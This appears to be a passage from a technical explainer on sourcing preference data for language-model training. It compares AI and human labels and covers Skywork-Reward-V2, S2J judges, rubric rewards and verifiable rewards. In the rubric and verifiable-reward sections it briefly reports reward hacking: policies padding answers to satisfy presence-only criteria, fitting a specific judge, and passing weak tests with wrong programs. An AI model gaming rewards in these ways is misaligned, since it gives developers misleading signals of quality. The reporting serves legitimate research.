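The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the preferred response in each pair, then ran DPO on the pairs. Another AI judge compared each model's responses to 2,048 test prompts against reference responses.

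With AI labels, the models made most of their progress within the first few hundred dollars. More spending helped little, and Olmo 3 7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000. With human labels, the models barely improved up to $1,000. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook AI labels on helpfulness for two of the three models. Banerjee and colleagues describe that budget as roughly a hundred times larger, but they tested no human helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human labels could overtake AI labels at a much lower budget. On summarization, human labels never caught up. The best win rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 72% with AI labels and 59% with human ones.

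In the summarization experiment, about 5,000 AI-labeled pairs brought most of the improvement, and 10,000 human-labeled pairs did not match it, so price alone doesn't explain the result. One reason may be that the two datasets contain different responses. A fairly recent model wrote the AI-labeled summaries, whereas Stiennon and colleagues collected the human comparisons in 2020, when models wrote worse summaries. Since training began by imitating the preferred responses, the AI-labeled data offered better text to imitate, regardless of who chose it. To compare the labels alone, people and the AI judge would have to label the same pairs.

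The AI evaluator might also have favored models trained on AI labels. The researchers reduced this risk by using models from different companies, Qwen-3-32B for labeling and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for evaluation. Models trained on AI labels also wrote shorter responses, so a preference for longer responses cannot explain their lead. On summarization, however, the instructions for both the labeler and the evaluator list coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria and play down polished prose. A policy trained on the AI labels has therefore already been trained to meet many of the evaluator's criteria. The evaluator's instructions also put brevity and clean formatting ahead of content. Summaries averaged 92 tokens after training on AI labels and 213 after training on human labels.

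To check the AI evaluator, two of the researchers each judged 50 of the test comparisons per task. On summarization, they agreed with each other 60% of the time, while one agreed with the AI evaluator 78% of the time and the other 66%. With so few comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 11 to 14 points. The researchers didn't report separate results for models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels, so the check can't show whether the evaluator favored either group.

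Human labels varied in quality too. Models trained on votes for Reddit comments did worse than untrained ones, probably because such votes reward humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. Splitting $13,000 between human and AI labels generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better of the two. But that experiment simply pooled the two kinds of data, and people may contribute more if their labels guide the AI judge.

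### A few human labels among millions

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a method for finding out which labels are right in a set of 40 million existing pairs, with people doing only a small part of the checking. The researchers gathered the pairs from public datasets, and almost all of them contain text written by language models.

The first stage ran for eight rounds on about a million pairs:

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair, such as the type of task, how controversial it was, and what a good response should contain.
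2. Annotators verified some of the pairs using these notes, search engines and AI tools, but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
4. For each test pair, a program retrieved similar unlabeled pairs, and it retrieved more of them where the reward model had done badly.
5. Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

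The fourth step concentrated the labeling where the reward model was wrong or unsure. If the model preferred the wrong response, the program retrieved eight similar pairs. If the model gave the right response a probability p above 0.5, the program retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. A probability of 0.7 led to three pairs, and 0.95 to one.

The second stage was automated. The program kept a pair if the reward model's ranking matched the existing label, and otherwise passed it to the AI judges. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided a further check. About 26 million pairs remained.

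Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months, and each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week, the total was probably nearer 100,000.

The researchers tested the parts of the procedure on its first round. When language models filtered new pairs without human help, the reward model's average score rose by only 0.1 point. Human filtering left it 2.3 points above the starting model. A further test varied what the annotators had to work with:

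| How people labeled the new pairs | Average reward model score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new pairs | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also saw the AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Unaided human judgment added 0.4 point, not much more than the AI judges alone. People with AI-written notes and AI tools added 3.2 points, so most of the benefit came from combining human judgment with AI help. On questions with an objective answer, AI judges alone matched the human-verified labels 75% of the time, and people without AI tools matched them 81% of the time. AI judges working from similar human-verified examples reached 93%. These figures somewhat overstate the combined method's advantage, because the people who made the verified labels had also used AI-written notes and AI tools.

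AI labels succeeded in the equal-cost experiment, where they turned base models into passable assistants. AI judges alone may have done worse here because they had to improve a reward model that was already good. The researchers also say they could not afford to run the latest reasoning models at full scale, so stronger judges might need less human help.

### Judges that reason before they score

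A *generative reward model* writes an analysis of the responses before it gives a verdict, which a standard reward model cannot do. More reasoning can make such a judge considerably more accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is correct, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% at its low reasoning setting, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. The project's own 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0% without writing an analysis, so training on good comparisons can partly make up for the lack of reasoning.

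A judge's ability to reason helps only if the judge uses it when comparing answers. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave several models problems to solve, then asked them to compare two solutions to each problem. The models chose the wrong solution for 15% to 35% of the problems they had solved correctly.

In one math problem, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the answer is 8 + 2 = 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this problem correctly, but when acting as a judge, it praised a response with the answer 4 and criticized the one with the answer 10.

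Sun and colleagues trained this model to solve each problem before judging the responses. It earned a reward of 0.5 for a good solution and another 0.5 for the right verdict. Before training, it misjudged the responses to 37.3% of the problems it could solve. Rewarding only the verdict reduced this to 30.4%, rewarding both reduced it to 21.1%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the original model's ability to solve a problem did little to help it judge the responses, and even the improved judge was far from reliable.

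When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, all the judges they tested reached about 95% accuracy. A developer who has a correct answer can therefore gain more by showing it to the judge than by training the judge to reason. But more accurate verdicts don't guarantee a better policy, as Raychev and colleagues found with creative writing.

### Rubrics

For open-ended tasks without a single correct answer, developers can give the judge a list of criteria, and part of the benefit comes from asking about one thing at a time. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared AI scores of summaries with human ones. A single overall score from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.36 with human scores, and one from a 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.47. Asking the larger model to score faithfulness, completeness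 and conciseness separately raised the correlation to 0.59. Checking each sentence and each key fact raised it to 0.65, so more specific questions improved the judge more than the larger model did. The paper cites a cost of more than $30,000 for detailed human feedback on 2,025 summaries, or about $15 each.

Those criteria are the same for every summary. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate list for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total weight of all of them. Suppose a user has a sudden headache, the worst of their life, and asks whether to take ibuprofen and go to bed. A short rubric might look like this:

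| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get emergency care now (essential) | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Mentions possible bleeding in the brain (important) | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Lists other warning signs, such as a stiff neck (optional) | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids recommending ibuprofen (pitfall) | 0.9 | no | yes |

Response A scores 1.7/2.9 = 0.59 and response B scores 1.2/2.9 = 0.41. The weights come from Gunjal and colleagues, whose rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria. They got better results overall with another version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

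HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, instead subtracts points when a response falls into a pitfall and divides by the positive points only, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Response A would then score (1.7 − 0.9)/2.0 = 0.40 and response B 0.15. An empty response would score 0, whereas the first rule gives it 0.31 for avoiding the pitfall. Both rules rank the responses to a prompt in the same order, and GRPO would train the policy the same way with either because it rescales rewards within each prompt.

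To measure the effect of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
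| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones, so an expert may only need to write or approve a good answer. Expert answers also seem to have been more useful as a guide for the grader than as demonstrations.

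HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it favors training with rubrics. GPT-4o mini also served as the judge in both training and evaluation, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. A separate comparison used GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test whose scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. Training with rubrics improved results there too, by up to 7% relative to training with the plain 1-to-10 score.

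Rubrics can lead to over-optimization too. If every criterion checks that something is present, a policy can raise its score by adding content and is never penalized for including too much. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 90% of the criteria in its own rubrics checked for the presence of content and 9% for its absence. The paper reports the same patterns in weaker form on HealthBench, where the shares are 76% and 23%.

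### Checks that a program can run

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the judge, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. This approach is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and Gunjal and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion. RLVR needs no comparisons or reward model, but someone has to supply problems with correct answers or adequate tests. Wen and colleagues found that if the tests are too easy, the policy can learn to pass them with wrong programs.

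Automatic checks can cover only part of many requests. Lambert gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can have a model write the poem with and without the letter rule, then label the first version preferred and the second rejected. This produces a comparison without human judgment, and a program can confirm that the first poem follows the rule, but not that it is a good poem.

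The researchers trained the S2J judge with both automatic checks and human preferences. A program checked the judge's own answers to mathematics and knowledge questions. For the knowledge questions, it also paired right responses with wrong ones. For open-ended requests, the researchers used human comparisons from HelpSteer3, a public dataset. The judge wrote its own response to each of these requests, and a Skywork reward model scored it. The response earned the reward if its score was closer to the score of the response people preferred than to the score of the one they rejected. If the reward model ranked the original pair wrongly, the researchers ignored its scores and rewarded only the judge's verdict on the pair.

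Sun and colleagues measured what each kind of data added:

| Training data | Accuracy on right and wrong answers | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics and knowledge questions | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| All of these and human comparisons | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Training on mathematics alone made the judge worse at predicting what people prefer. Adding the human comparisons made it better at this than it had been before the mathematics training, and also improved its accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones.

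### Where human work goes now

People now do more of their work before and after the judging. Lambert writes that, apart from preference data, people mainly write prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Experts also write reference answers and rubrics, and developers choose the principles in a constitution. A single sentence in a constitution can affect every label, so a mistake there does more damage than one careless comparison. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a larger group revise them.

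People who compare responses increasingly follow criteria they didn't write. In the Skywork project, annotators applied the guideline an AI had written for each pair, gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. This made the labels more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that it may miss minority preferences. They also found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code, where few annotators were experts in every topic.

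People also have to audit the AI judges. Majority voting cannot replace these audits, because repeated verdicts from one model share its biases. In the equal-cost experiment, an average of 92% of the judge's 32 votes on each helpfulness pair agreed with the majority, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

A useful audit needs far more than 50 comparisons. To estimate a judge's rate of agreement with people to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs about 380 comparisons. At $1.30 each, they would cost about $500, more than the $200 to $400 that bought most of the benefit of AI labels. To check whether the judge favors one kind of model over another, the developer would need that many for each kind.
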